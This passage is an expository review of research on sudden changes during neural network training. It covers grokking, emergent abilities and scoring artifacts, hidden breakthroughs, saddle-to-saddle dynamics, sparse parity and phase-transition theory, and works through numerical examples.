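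Chou and colleagues call this case spurious grokking. The label fits because the representation first deteriorated, whereas in their other tasks the critical dimension fell from the start. Anyone who saw only the accuracy curve would mistake this damage and recovery for a long delay before the network suddenly learned to generalise. The unusual training recipe can't justify the label, because the lazy-to-rich account can still explain the delay. Large starting weights make training lazy, and Kumar and colleagues removed the delay on MNIST by lowering α without changing the size of the weights. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified linear models, even treats grokking in general as a special case of a badly initialised network.

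The same measures also changed during double descent, in which test performance improves, worsens and improves again. Chou and colleagues produced double descent by training a photo classifier with some deliberately wrong labels. As test accuracy fell, the critical dimension rose, and a newly trained readout predicted the true labels better than the network's own readout. When all the labels were correct, neither the double descent nor these warning signs appeared.

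### Rapid changes in how neurons share information

Other researchers describe grokking as a phase transition. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, measured how the neurons in a small network share information. For example, two neurons might each track a different light switch, while a third is active when exactly one switch is on. If all four combinations of switch positions are equally common, the state of one neuron doesn't help predict another's, but the states of any two determine the third. This joint information is called synergy. If all three neurons copied the same switch, their information would be redundant instead.

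One study trained a network with 250 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the pairs for training and five random seeds. To make the calculation manageable, the researchers sorted the neurons into ten groups with similar activity and searched for the combinations of groups with the most synergy and the most redundancy. With a weight decay of 0.1, synergy rose rapidly while redundancy fell, then synergy dropped and rose rapidly again. Test accuracy then increased as synergy fell again. With a weight decay of 2.0, synergy had a single, larger peak, and test accuracy rose directly afterwards.

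The synergy curves are evidence of rapid internal change before the accuracy jump. They don't establish a phase transition in the physics sense, because Clauw and colleagues did not test whether the change became sharper in larger networks. When they retrained the high-synergy neurons on their own, these neurons generalised about as well as the full network, or sooner than it did. But in the networks with the clearest synergy peak, the remaining neurons performed almost as well, so the causal role of synergy is uncertain. Clauw and colleagues call this result preliminary.

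### Early warning from the shape of the representation

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measured nearly the same thing as Chou and colleagues, also at the input to the final layer. ILDR is the average squared distance between the centres of the clouds, divided by the average squared distance of points from their own cloud's centre. If the centres are 4 units apart and the average squared distance of points from their centre is 8, the ratio is 16/8 = 2. If that average falls to 2, the ratio rises to 8. Golwala computed the ratio on test examples, took a baseline at step 3,000 and raised a flag when the ratio passed 2.5 times that baseline.

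Across eight seeds on multiplication modulo 97, the flag came an average of 950 steps before grokking. The lead was 2,900 steps for division and 14,800 steps for composing permutations, though each of those figures comes from one seed. These leads are measured to the point where test accuracy passed 95%, but accuracy starts rising earlier. In a separate check with five seeds, test accuracy 200 steps after the flag was already between 32% and 99% in four seeds and 7% in the fifth, compared with about 1% for guessing. On this task, the flag seems to come close to the start of the rise.

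The lead vanished or reversed when the network trained on 40% or 50% of the data. Golwala infers that reorganisation and generalisation happen almost together with that much data. The timing of the baseline is a simpler explanation. The flag can't come before step 3,000, and these networks passed 95% at steps 3,000 and 3,100, so it could come at most 100 steps earlier.

Golwala also reports that the variance of the ratio fell 1,696-fold after grokking, and takes this as evidence of a phase transition. But in the same run, the standard deviation fell only from 122% of the mean to 62%. Both figures can be right only if the mean was about 21 times higher before grokking than after it, yet Golwala describes the ratio as settling at a high value afterwards. The reported drop in variance is therefore weak evidence of a phase transition.

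When Golwala cut weight decay to a tenth at the flag, the average time to grok rose from about 5,600 steps to about 16,300. This shows that weight decay still mattered at that point. It doesn't show that the flag marks a special moment, because there is no comparison with the same cut made at other times.

### Gradient avalanches

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, looked at gradients instead of representations. The method links the weights in an artificial network. Any weight with an unusually large gradient passes 30% of it to its neighbours, which may then cross the threshold and pass some on in turn. The number of transfers is the size of the avalanche. Wang compared eight networks with between 81 and 2,001 weights and biases, and fitted the largest avalanche to this formula:

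largest avalanche ∝ (number of weights and biases)^D

D measures how the largest avalanche grows with network size. At D = 1, doubling the network doubles the largest avalanche. Wang found D ≈ 0.90 before the jump in test accuracy and D ≈ 1.20 afterwards, so doubling the network multiplies the largest avalanche by about 1.87 before the jump and 2.30 after it. With random gradients, D was 0.99.

The task was the two-switch problem, whose four cases were used for both training and testing. A jump in test accuracy on this task can't be grokking, because the test has no unseen examples. Wang reports that a companion study found the same pattern in a transformer learning addition modulo 59, with separate test data.

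Wang's measurements of D do not show how fast any one network changed. Wang describes the rise in D as continuous, but each value combines networks of all eight sizes, whose accuracy jumped anywhere between epoch 12 and epoch 134. The combined curve could therefore rise slowly even if every network switched in a single step. Wang also split each run at its own jump, but this gives only one value before the jump and one after, which is not enough to measure the speed of the change.

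Wang also found that the weights became more concentrated for about 50 epochs around the jump. In the network used as an illustration, accuracy jumped at epoch 27, so the change in the weights was not short compared with the training before the jump.

### Whether the results conflict

| Study | What it measured | Task | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | Separation of answers at the input to the final layer | Addition, permutations, parity | Improvement begins before test accuracy rises; its speed is unclear |
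| Clauw and colleagues | Synergy and redundancy among hidden neurons | Addition | Synergy rises rapidly before test accuracy does |
| Golwala | Distance between answers relative to their spread, at the input to the final layer | Modular arithmetic, permutations | Ratio passes a threshold before accuracy reaches 95%, when data are scarce |
| Wang | Growth of gradient avalanches with network size | Two-switch problem | Higher values after the jump than before |

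Most of the disagreement is about the words "gradual" and "phase transition". Chou et al. and Golwala measured similar quantities, and both found that answers start to separate before the network generalises fully. Golwala's flag is compatible with gradual improvement, because a slow rise can cross a threshold just as a fast one can. Synergy is a different quantity, and could peak sharply while the separation of answers improved steadily. Gradients are even less closely related to that separation, because they describe how training is about to change the weights rather than what the network represents.

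Networks trained on modular addition also changed at different speeds, forming the trigonometric circuit slowly and removing memorised answers faster. The internal change therefore usually starts before the jump in test accuracy, but part of it may still be abrupt. To find out, researchers would need to take all of these measurements on the same runs, at every layer, with checkpoints close enough together to compare the speed of internal change on the plateau with its speed during the jump.

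## Can the choice of measurement create or hide a jump?

The studies of grokking disagree partly because they measured different quantities. But the same quantity from the same training run can also look abrupt or gradual, depending on how researchers score it, which axis they plot it on and what they average it with.

### All-or-nothing scores

The best-known dispute about measurement concerns large language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule.

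A language model writes its answer as a series of tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or a digit. A common scoring rule, exact match, gives 1 point if every token is right and 0 otherwise. If each token is right with probability p, and errors are independent, a ten-token answer is entirely right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens | Answers entirely right |
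|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

For ten-token answers, raising per-token accuracy by one percentage point adds about 0.4 points to the exact-match score when accuracy starts at 70%, but nearly ten points when it starts at 99%. A small test exaggerates this contrast. A model that gets 60% of its tokens right gets about one answer in 165 fully right, so it will score zero on a 100-question test more often than not.

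Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the choice of score can create a jump, using four models from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers fixed and changed only the score. Exact match jumped with model size, but the number of tokens that would need correcting fell smoothly. When they added test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact match. Four model sizes are too few to show the curve's shape in detail, but the comparison isolates the effect of the score.

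Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92% of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, neither of which gives partial credit. They also deliberately produced an apparent jump in networks that compress and reconstruct photographs. These networks improved steadily with size, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff.

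### Jumps across model sizes and jumps during training

Each point on a plot of emergent abilities is a separate, fully trained network. A jump between a model with 7 billion weights and one with 13 billion is a difference between two networks, neither of which went through that change. In grokking, a single network changes during training. The formula for exact match applies to both, because p can rise with model size or with training time. The experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues only compared fully trained models, so they don't show how much of any jump during training comes from the score.

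Exact match can't explain grokking on modular addition, where the answer is a single token. Test loss, a continuous score, also fell abruptly in the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied. A threshold can still exaggerate a jump in simpler models. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) attributes the delay in such models to test loss falling more slowly than training loss, because the gradients come from the training loss. Suppose both losses start at 1, the training loss halves every 100 steps and the test loss every 1,000, and an answer counts as correct once its loss is below 0.01. Training answers pass that threshold at about step 660 and test answers at about step 6,640. If the test examples have similar losses, they pass it almost together, so test accuracy jumps even though the test loss has kept halving every 1,000 steps.

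A sharp fall in a continuous score doesn't prove that the network's internals changed sharply. Google PAIR, a research group, describes a small network whose test loss dropped steeply while most of its weights moved smoothly from the memorising solution to the generalising one. The drop came when weight decay removed the last weights attached to irrelevant inputs.

### Replies to the scoring argument

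One reply is that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a jump in scores to an athlete whose jump height improves steadily but who suddenly starts to clear a one-metre hurdle. Many real tasks need a long chain of correct steps, and researchers may not know how to break a task into steps until a model can do it. They may then be unable to predict the jump even if every underlying skill improves smoothly. This is a good reason to take such jumps seriously in practice, but the internal change may still be gradual.

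Other replies dispute the claim that continuous scores remove the jump. Wei shows that on one task, writing English in phonetic symbols, the loss curve itself bends sharply at a certain model size. He also reports that loss improved in small models whose accuracy was still near chance, but that he and his co-authors could not use this to predict when accuracy would rise. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some emergent abilities may be real, but claim that researchers' analyses produced some of the reported ones.

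Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for jumps within training runs by evaluating checkpoints from three language models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, accuracy stayed at about 25%, the level of guessing, until the pretraining loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then climbed. The probability that the models gave to the right option, a continuous score, began to improve at the same threshold, so the scoring rule did not create this plateau.

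A third score, the Brier score, improved before the threshold. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. But a model can improve it without learning any answers. With four options, a model that always puts all its confidence in one and is right a quarter of the time averages 1.5, and it can lower that to 0.75 by giving each option a probability of 25%. Du and colleagues therefore conclude that the early improvement reflected nothing better than guessing. The same problem may affect some of the evidence against jumps, because Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to show that jumps disappeared in LaMDA, a family of Google models.

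Du and colleagues' result is good evidence for a real plateau but not for a sudden jump. After the threshold, the scores climbed gradually as the loss fell. The checkpoints were also about 43 billion training tokens apart, too far to show how abruptly the climb began.

### Logarithmic time axes

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so steps 10 to 100 take up as much width as steps 10,000 to 100,000. Changes late in training therefore look compressed. A rise from step 10,000 to step 20,000 fills half of a linear axis that runs from 0 to 20,000. On a logarithmic axis that runs from 10 to 20,000, the same rise fills about 9%, because log(20,000/10,000) ÷ log(20,000/10) = 0.301 ÷ 3.301 = 0.091.

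A logarithmic step axis makes the rise in accuracy in the original grokking result look more sudden. In the best-known run of Power and colleagues, test accuracy rose between about step 100,000 and step 1,000,000. That interval takes up 90% of a linear axis but only 20% of a logarithmic one that starts at step 10. Windows on Theory describes the increase as "relatively sharp".

Researchers have good reasons to use logarithmic axes. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), which compares 384 training configurations, notes that the delay before grokking can vary by orders of magnitude, and a linear axis would crowd the quick runs together at one end. Wei defends logarithmic axes for model size because developers tend to multiply the size of their models, for example from 8 to 62 to 540 billion weights. When he replotted one of his curves on a linear axis, the rise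 between 7 and 13 billion weights remained. For a single training run, however, a linear axis is better for checking how fast a change happens, because it gives every training step the same width.

### Averages over runs

An average can make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose ten runs each jump from 0% to 100% in a single step, the first at step 1,000, the second at step 2,000, and so on to step 10,000. Their mean rises by ten percentage points every thousand steps. With hundreds of runs spread evenly over the same period, the mean would be almost a straight line, although no run improved gradually. The median would stay near 0% for the first half of that period and then jump to 100%. Neither the mean nor the median shows when each run changed.

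Summaries can also hide an entire type of outcome. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) maps how networks learn addition modulo 113 across many training settings, and labels each setting with the outcome that most of its seeds reached. One of the four outcomes, generalising at once, never appears on the map because it was always in the minority.

Researchers can avoid this blurring by aligning each run to its own jump. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) covers networks that grokked between epoch 29 and epoch 3,000. It measures time as (epoch − g)/g, where g is the epoch when a network grokked, so every jump falls at zero. But this scale hides how long a change took. The interval from −0.1 to 0.1 spans about six epochs in the fastest network and 600 in the slowest. Aligning runs can also create a jump where none exists. If someone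 aligns curves of pure noise at their steepest rises and averages them, the average will show a step at zero.

### Results that fall into two clusters

Most plots of ability against model size show one run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds at each size. In one experiment, they trained small transformers on additions with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds per network size. The smallest networks all failed. At many larger sizes, the results fell into a low cluster and a high cluster, with few networks in between.

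As network size increased, the most common score jumped from low to high, while the mean rose more smoothly. The share of networks in the high cluster mostly grew gradually, so anyone who trains only one network at each size could see a jump by luck. If 40% of networks succeed at one size and 60% at the next, one run at each size will show a failure followed by a success 36% of the time. On a related counting task, some seeds produced an abrupt curve and others a nearly straight one, with the same data and settings.

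The clusters did not come from the scoring rule. When Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer, the two clusters remained. They did find one abrupt change as network size increased. Successful runs first appeared when a network had three layers, or two attention heads (parallel units for combining information from different tokens) in each layer. They interpret this as the minimum capacity the task requires. Most networks began to succeed only at larger sizes.

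Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters in two other settings:

- They gave Qwen2.5, a family of language models, random weights in the last attention layer and the output layer, and then trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, the 80 copies of the smaller model split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or above. The low group had failed to learn the answer format, so the split was mainly about format rather than knowledge. It also appeared in the loss on MMLU, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). The overall training loss showed no such split.
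- They trained networks to turn English statements into questions. With training data that mostly favoured the correct grammatical rule, most six-layer networks scored 100% on the deciding test and some scored 0%, while three-layer networks formed one cluster around 70%.

Wei gives the example of tasks on which models get worse as they grow and then suddenly improve, and he doubts that any change of score would smooth out such a curve. On the counting task, mean accuracy also fell and then rose as the networks became wider, but the dip came from a change in how many runs succeeded. The mean of the successful runs rose throughout.

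Two clusters of scores at the end of training show that the outcome is close to all-or-nothing, but not how quickly any network reached its cluster. A network could move from the low cluster to the high one over most of its training, so measuring the speed of the change requires scores from checkpoints along the way.

### Splitting the loss by example and by direction

Averaging can also hide jumps within a single run. Researchers usually plot the loss averaged over many examples, so if a model learns different skills at different times, many small drops can add up to a smooth curve. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for recovering these drops.

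POLCA first separates the loss by example, and then separates each example's loss by direction. A direction is a particular combination of changes to the weights. Between two nearby checkpoints, the contribution of one direction to the change in an example's loss is approximately:

contribution ≈ slope of the loss in that direction × distance the weights moved in it + a correction for curvature

Suppose the weights move 0.1 in one direction, where the slope of the loss on one example is −3, and 0.2 in another, where the slope is 1. Ignoring curvature, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.3 and the second raises it by 0.2. The example's total loss falls by only 0.1, which hides most of the drop from the first movement.

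Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions in which the loss curved most steeply and dropped those in which the average loss rose over training. For each remaining direction, they added up each token's contributions over time and grouped tokens with similarly shaped curves. They first applied this method to a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers, measuring the loss on 5,000 answer tokens every 20 steps.

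They knew which skills to expect on this task, so they could check the clusters. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions (units, tens and so on) but not the digits that need a carry. In the best cluster for carrying, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, hardly better than the 45–50% expected from random digits. The best cluster reached 97% with POLCA and 79% with an older method that splits the loss by individual weights. These comparisons are good evidence that the directions pick out a real skill that the overall loss obscures.

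The evidence that the skill arrived suddenly is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues define a breakthrough as the point where a curve's rate of change shifts most over 100 steps. They call it hidden if it comes, on average, after step 1,000, when the overall loss has flattened. They found hidden breakthroughs in 35.5% of the POLCA clusters and in none of the clusters from ordinary loss curves. But every curve has a point where its rate shifts most, even if it bends gently or is flat and noisy. So the result shows that POLCA finds more late changes, but some of those changes may not have been abrupt.

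Kangaslahti and colleagues also applied POLCA to a small language model trained on English Wikipedia. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and its curve moved in the opposite direction to that of similar phrases that don't rename a noun. They had no list of expected skills for Wikipedia text, so they labelled the clusters by their most common grammatical patterns and then refined the labels by hand. People can find a plausible label for many groups of words, so the evidence for these clusters is weaker than for the carrying clusters.

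### What a sound test of suddenness needs

The score should be continuous, and it should improve only when performance on the task improves. Continuity does not guarantee this, as the Brier score shows. A study can also report exact match, using enough test questions to distinguish low accuracy from zero. Some properties of interest, such as misalignment, do not yet have an established continuous score.

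Checkpoints need to be close enough together for several to fall within the change. If a score is low at one checkpoint and high at the next, the gap between them is only an upper limit on how long the change took. Saving a large model every 20 steps would take a lot of storage, but researchers can rerun training from an earlier checkpoint and save more often around the change.

They also need several seeds, and should measure when the change happens and how long it lasts in each run before averaging. In the ten-run example, each jump lasts one step, but the mean takes 9,000 steps to go from 10% to 100%.

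A control run shows what the same analysis finds when there is no sudden change to find, as the control group did in Löwe and colleagues' experiment on insight. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* uses networks that never grokked as controls. Its measure of how gradient avalanches grow with network size fell from 1.12 to 0.92 around grokking, but stayed above 1 in the controls. That makes it less likely that long training alone caused the fall. But Wang measured a rise on the two-switch problem, so the direction of the change is not a general sign of learning. Controls also matter because a wide search will find some jumps by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 scores per task and ten model families, or roughly 88,000 combinations. If noise produced a convincing jump in one case out of 10,000, there would be about nine false discoveries.

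Researchers should then compare how well a smooth curve and a step fit each run. A quick alternative is the breakthroughness score that Zhao and colleagues use, which divides the total gain by the median change between neighbouring points. Successive scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 give 100/25 = 4, while 0, 1, 2, 99 and 100 give 100/1 = 100. But a high value can reflect a very flat plateau rather than a large jump. For example, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 5 and 5.1 give 51, although the total gain is only about five points. Fitting an S-shaped curve with an adjustable width is more informative, because it estimates how long the change lasted. If the best-fitting width is shorter than the gap between checkpoints, the data fit a step but can't rule out a smooth change.

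## Why can small, gradual updates produce a sudden change?

Each training step changes a network's weights only slightly, but the loss can stay almost flat for thousands of steps and then fall quickly. This can happen even when the score is continuous and the checkpoints are closely spaced. The simplest network that behaves this way has only two weights.

### Two weights in a row

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied deep linear networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. These networks have several layers but no ReLU or similar function between them. A single layer could compute the same answers, but the extra layers change how the network learns.

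Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, so that overall it multiplies the input by u = ab. The right multiplier is s, and the loss is ½(s − ab)². With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at these rates:

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Here t is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Each weight's speed depends on the size of the other weight, so two small weights hold each other back. If they start equal they stay equal, and their product changes at this rate:

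du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The speed depends on both how much the network has learned (u) and how much it has left to learn (s − u). While u is tiny it grows like money at compound interest. With s = 1, it increases tenfold every 1.15 units of time. Growth is fastest halfway to the target and slows down near it, which gives an S-shaped curve. Starting from u = 0.0001:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
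|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Loss | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.495 | 0.462 | 0.297 | 0.049 | 0.002 |

In the first two units of time, the weights change at a steady percentage rate and u grows more than fiftyfold, but the loss falls by only about 1%.

Solving the equation for s = 1 gives the time to get from a starting value u₀ to any later value u:

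t = ½ ln[u(1 − u₀) / (u₀(1 − u))]

The network gets halfway to the target at time 4.6 when u₀ = 0.0001, and at time 9.2 when u₀ = 0.00000001. The rise from 10% to 90% of the target takes ½ ln 81, or about 2.2, in both cases. A smaller start therefore lengthens the plateau but not the rise. With a learning rate of 0.001, the rise takes about 2,200 steps, and no single step changes u by more than about 0.0005.

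Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, show that the rise's share of training time approaches zero as the starting weights do, but the share shrinks very slowly because the length of the plateau depends on the logarithm of the starting value. When u starts at 10⁻⁴, the rise takes up 39% of the time needed to reach 90%, and when u starts at 10⁻⁸, it takes up 21%. For the share to fall to 10%, u would have to start at about 10⁻¹⁸. Two layers therefore easily produce a plateau, but the starting weights must be extremely small for the change to be very short compared with the training before it.

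A network with a single weight w has no plateau. The weight changes at a rate of s − w, so the network learns fastest at the start. With s = 1, it takes 2.2 units of time to go from 10% to 90%, the same as the two-layer network, so the second layer delays the rise but doesn't make it faster.

The hidden neuron's activity is proportional to a, which is the square root of u. It reaches half its final size when u is 0.25, at time 4.1, shortly before the output reaches its own halfway point at 4.6. In this model the representation changes quickly, at nearly the same time as the loss, but in the modular-addition networks much of the circuit formed long before test accuracy rose. The two-weight network also can't explain the delay in grokking by itself, because its training loss has a plateau too, whereas in grokking only the fall in test loss is delayed.

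### Saddle points and staircases

If a and b are both exactly zero, both gradients are zero and training never begins. This point is a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. With s = 1, the loss there is 0.5. Moving both weights to 0.1 lowers it to 0.490, while moving one to 0.1 and the other to −0.1 raises it to 0.510.

Gradients are small near a saddle point, so training is slow there. But any small start with a and b equal and positive leads downhill, so the network can get away without climbing over a barrier or taking a lucky step. Saxe and colleagues note that deep linear networks have no false minima. Every point with zero gradient is either a best possible solution or a saddle.

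Most tasks involve more than one thing to learn. Saxe and colleagues split the relation between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, each with its own strength s and its own S-curve. Suppose three patterns have strengths 4, 2 and 1, all starting at 0.0001. They are half learned at times 1.3, 2.5 and 4.6. The total loss starts at 10.5, then drops to about 2.5, 0.5 and zero, with a pause before each drop, so its graph looks like a staircase. In a single-layer network, all three patterns would be half learned at time 0.7, and the loss would fall in one smooth curve.

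Saxe and colleagues used this result to model how children learn categories. Their network learned the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. It first separated animals from plants, which is the stronger pattern, and later separated the bird from the fish and the tree from the flower. Along the way, it made errors that were not in its data. For example, it predicted more and more strongly that a salmon can fly while it treated animals alike, and this prediction weakened once it could tell birds from fish.

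Other researchers call this movement from one saddle to the next "saddle-to-saddle" dynamics. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reviews this work, which includes a proof for one family of nonlinear networks with restricted inputs. The exact curves apply under narrower conditions. They assume a small learning rate, uncorrelated inputs, and small starting weights of similar size in each layer, and they don't cover networks that have already learned a lot when training begins. In one comparison, networks with a nonlinear function between layers followed the predicted curves fairly closely, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task.

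### Hidden progress in learning parities

On some tasks, partial knowledge does not improve accuracy, so measuring accuracy can't reveal it. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied sparse parity, in which the answer is the product of a few of the inputs, each 1 or −1. If three inputs matter, multiplying only two of them gives the right answer half the time, which is no better than guessing. Each training step used fresh examples, so the networks couldn't succeed by memorising. In almost all the network designs, error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell rapidly.

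Two results suggest that this is not a random search that eventually succeeds by chance, though it looks like one. A random search would be more likely to first succeed on its first try than on any later one, but Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes in a million runs. Runs with the same starting weights also took similar amounts of time even when trained on different examples, so the starting weights mattered more than chance during training.

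From the first step, the gradient differs between relevant and irrelevant inputs. Suppose a ReLU neuron has five inputs, each with a weight of 1, and only the first two inputs determine the right answer. The neuron is active when most of the inputs are 1. If the loss is minus the right answer times the neuron's output, the average gradient is −0.1875 for each of the first two weights and 0.0625 for each of the other three. Gradient descent therefore raises the first two weights and lowers the others.

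The gradient for each weight depends on the right answer, a product of the relevant inputs, multiplied by that weight's input. A relevant input cancels out and leaves a shorter product, while an irrelevant one makes the product longer. The neuron's majority vote correlates more strongly with the shorter product, and Barak and colleagues call the difference between the two correlations a Fourier gap. This gap is tiny on large problems (on the order of a thousandth with 100 inputs, four of them relevant), so a small batch gives only a faint signal and the network needs many steps to build on it.

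To show why the loss stays flat meanwhile, Barak and colleagues analysed an idealised network. It splits the inputs into groups with one relevant input each, takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the sums together. With three groups, and all weights starting at 1, the average gradient changes only the relevant weights. Each of them grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two:

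dw/dt = w²

This is faster than compound interest, because the percentage growth rate itself increases. With 100 inputs in each group, the 99 irrelevant ones add noise with a typical size of about 10, which hides the relevant weight until it is about as large:

| Time | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant weight | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 50.2% | 53% | 66% | 94% | 100% |

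Barak and colleagues prove that, with three or more relevant inputs, the share of time this network spends near chance accuracy approaches 100% as the groups grow. In the three-group example, accuracy stays below 51% for about 72% of the time with 100 inputs per group, and about 97% with 10,000. Progress is continual but far from steady, because the relevant weight also grows mostly at the end.

In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It grew during the plateau and distinguished networks learning parity from networks trained on random labels. Their proof for ordinary ReLU networks doesn't explain the long plateaus with small batches, because it requires batches so large that the relevant inputs stand out after a single step. A hard task also doesn't always produce a plateau. For example, in two wide network designs with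 a polynomial in place of the ReLU, error fell steadily from the start.

### What physicists mean by a phase transition

Papers on grokking often call any fast change a phase transition, but the term has a narrower meaning in physics. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, explain it with the example of water and vapour. Physicists describe the state of a system like this by an order parameter, a quantity that differs clearly between the two phases, such as density for water and vapour.

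In a large system, the probability of each value of the order parameter Φ is roughly proportional to:

e^(−d × S(Φ))

Here d is the size of the system, such as the number of particles, and S is a curve that does not depend on d. The system spends most of its time where S is lowest. In a first-order transition, S has two valleys, and changing an outside condition makes the second valley lower than the first. The most probable state then switches from the first valley to the second without passing through the values in between.

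The switch is perfectly sharp only in an infinite system. If the valleys are equally wide and the second is lower by δ, the probability of being in the second is 1/(1 + e^(−dδ)). Raising this probability from 10% to 90% takes a change in δ of 4.39/d. That is 0.044 for a system of size 100 and 0.00044 for one of size 10,000, so the change is continuous but steeper in larger systems. To show that a network has a phase transition in this sense, researchers have to show that the change becomes sharper as the network grows. The two-weight network doesn't qualify because its size is fixed.

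### Grokking as a first-order transition

Rubin and colleagues applied this theory to two tasks. In one, a network with one hidden layer learns from examples to reproduce a "teacher" formula that combines a straight-line part and a cubic part. The other is modular addition. For the teacher task, the order parameter measures how closely a hidden neuron's weights line up with the teacher's.

The theory predicts three phases as the network gets more data or less noise. At first, every neuron stays near zero overlap with the teacher. In the second, mixed phase, some neurons remain near zero while others line up with the teacher. In the last phase, all of them line up. A neuron's most probable states are therefore far apart, but the network as a whole can still change gradually as more neurons switch. On modular addition, the predicted error stays constant until the mixed phase begins, then shrinks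 by about 30% over that phase. Even in an infinite network, the error curve bends sharply rather than dropping vertically.

To test the theory on the teacher task, Rubin and colleagues trained sets of 200 networks at several sizes, starting with 700 hidden neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. As they scaled up all three, the transition to learning the cubic part became sharper. Clauw and colleagues lacked this evidence when they called grokking a phase transition. For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues solved their equations numerically and found the results consistent with another researcher's experiments, which is a weaker test.

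The paper presents its main results as "claims" with supporting derivations, which become exact only in the limit where the number of hidden neurons and the number of inputs both grow without bound. The number of neurons must grow as the square of the number of inputs on the teacher task, and as its fourth power on modular addition. For the teacher task, the amount of data and the noise must also grow or shrink at set rates. The derivations replace sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the gap between training and test performance that helps make grokking distinctive. The version for modular addition uses the complete addition table and an unusual weight penalty that makes the equations solvable.

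The theory also describes networks at equilibrium, after noisy training has run until the distribution of weights stops changing. It predicts how the final state depends on the amount of data, the noise or the network's width, but not when a single run will improve. Later accounts sometimes confuse the two. The survey *Grokking as a Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) restates the result as a theorem in which training time can also drive the transition, and adds a formula for the length of the delay. An equilibrium theory can't support that claim, because it doesn't include training time.

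### The trade-off between fit and complexity

Singular learning theory predicts sudden switches for another reason. It is a branch of Bayesian statistics, in which a learner gives some probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates those probabilities as data arrive. Chen and colleagues use it to compare regions of weight space. If we ignore smaller terms, the probability of a region is proportional to e^(−F), where F is called the free energy:

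F = nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of examples, L is the lowest loss in the region, and λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. The logarithm is natural. In simple cases, λ is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises as the weights move away from the solution. A solution with many flat directions has a low λ, and many nearby weight settings work equally well, so together they receive a lot of probability.

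The penalty for a poor fit grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for complexity grows only with its logarithm. A simple solution with a higher loss can therefore be more probable than a complex one on a small dataset and less probable on a large one. Suppose the complex solution's loss is 0.01 lower and its λ is 10 higher. The two are equally probable when 0.01n = 10 log n, which happens near n = 9,100. At 8,000 examples the simple solution is about 19,000 times as probable, and at 10,000 the complex one is about 2,700 times as probable. The free energies change smoothly with n, but the more probable solution switches over a fairly narrow range.

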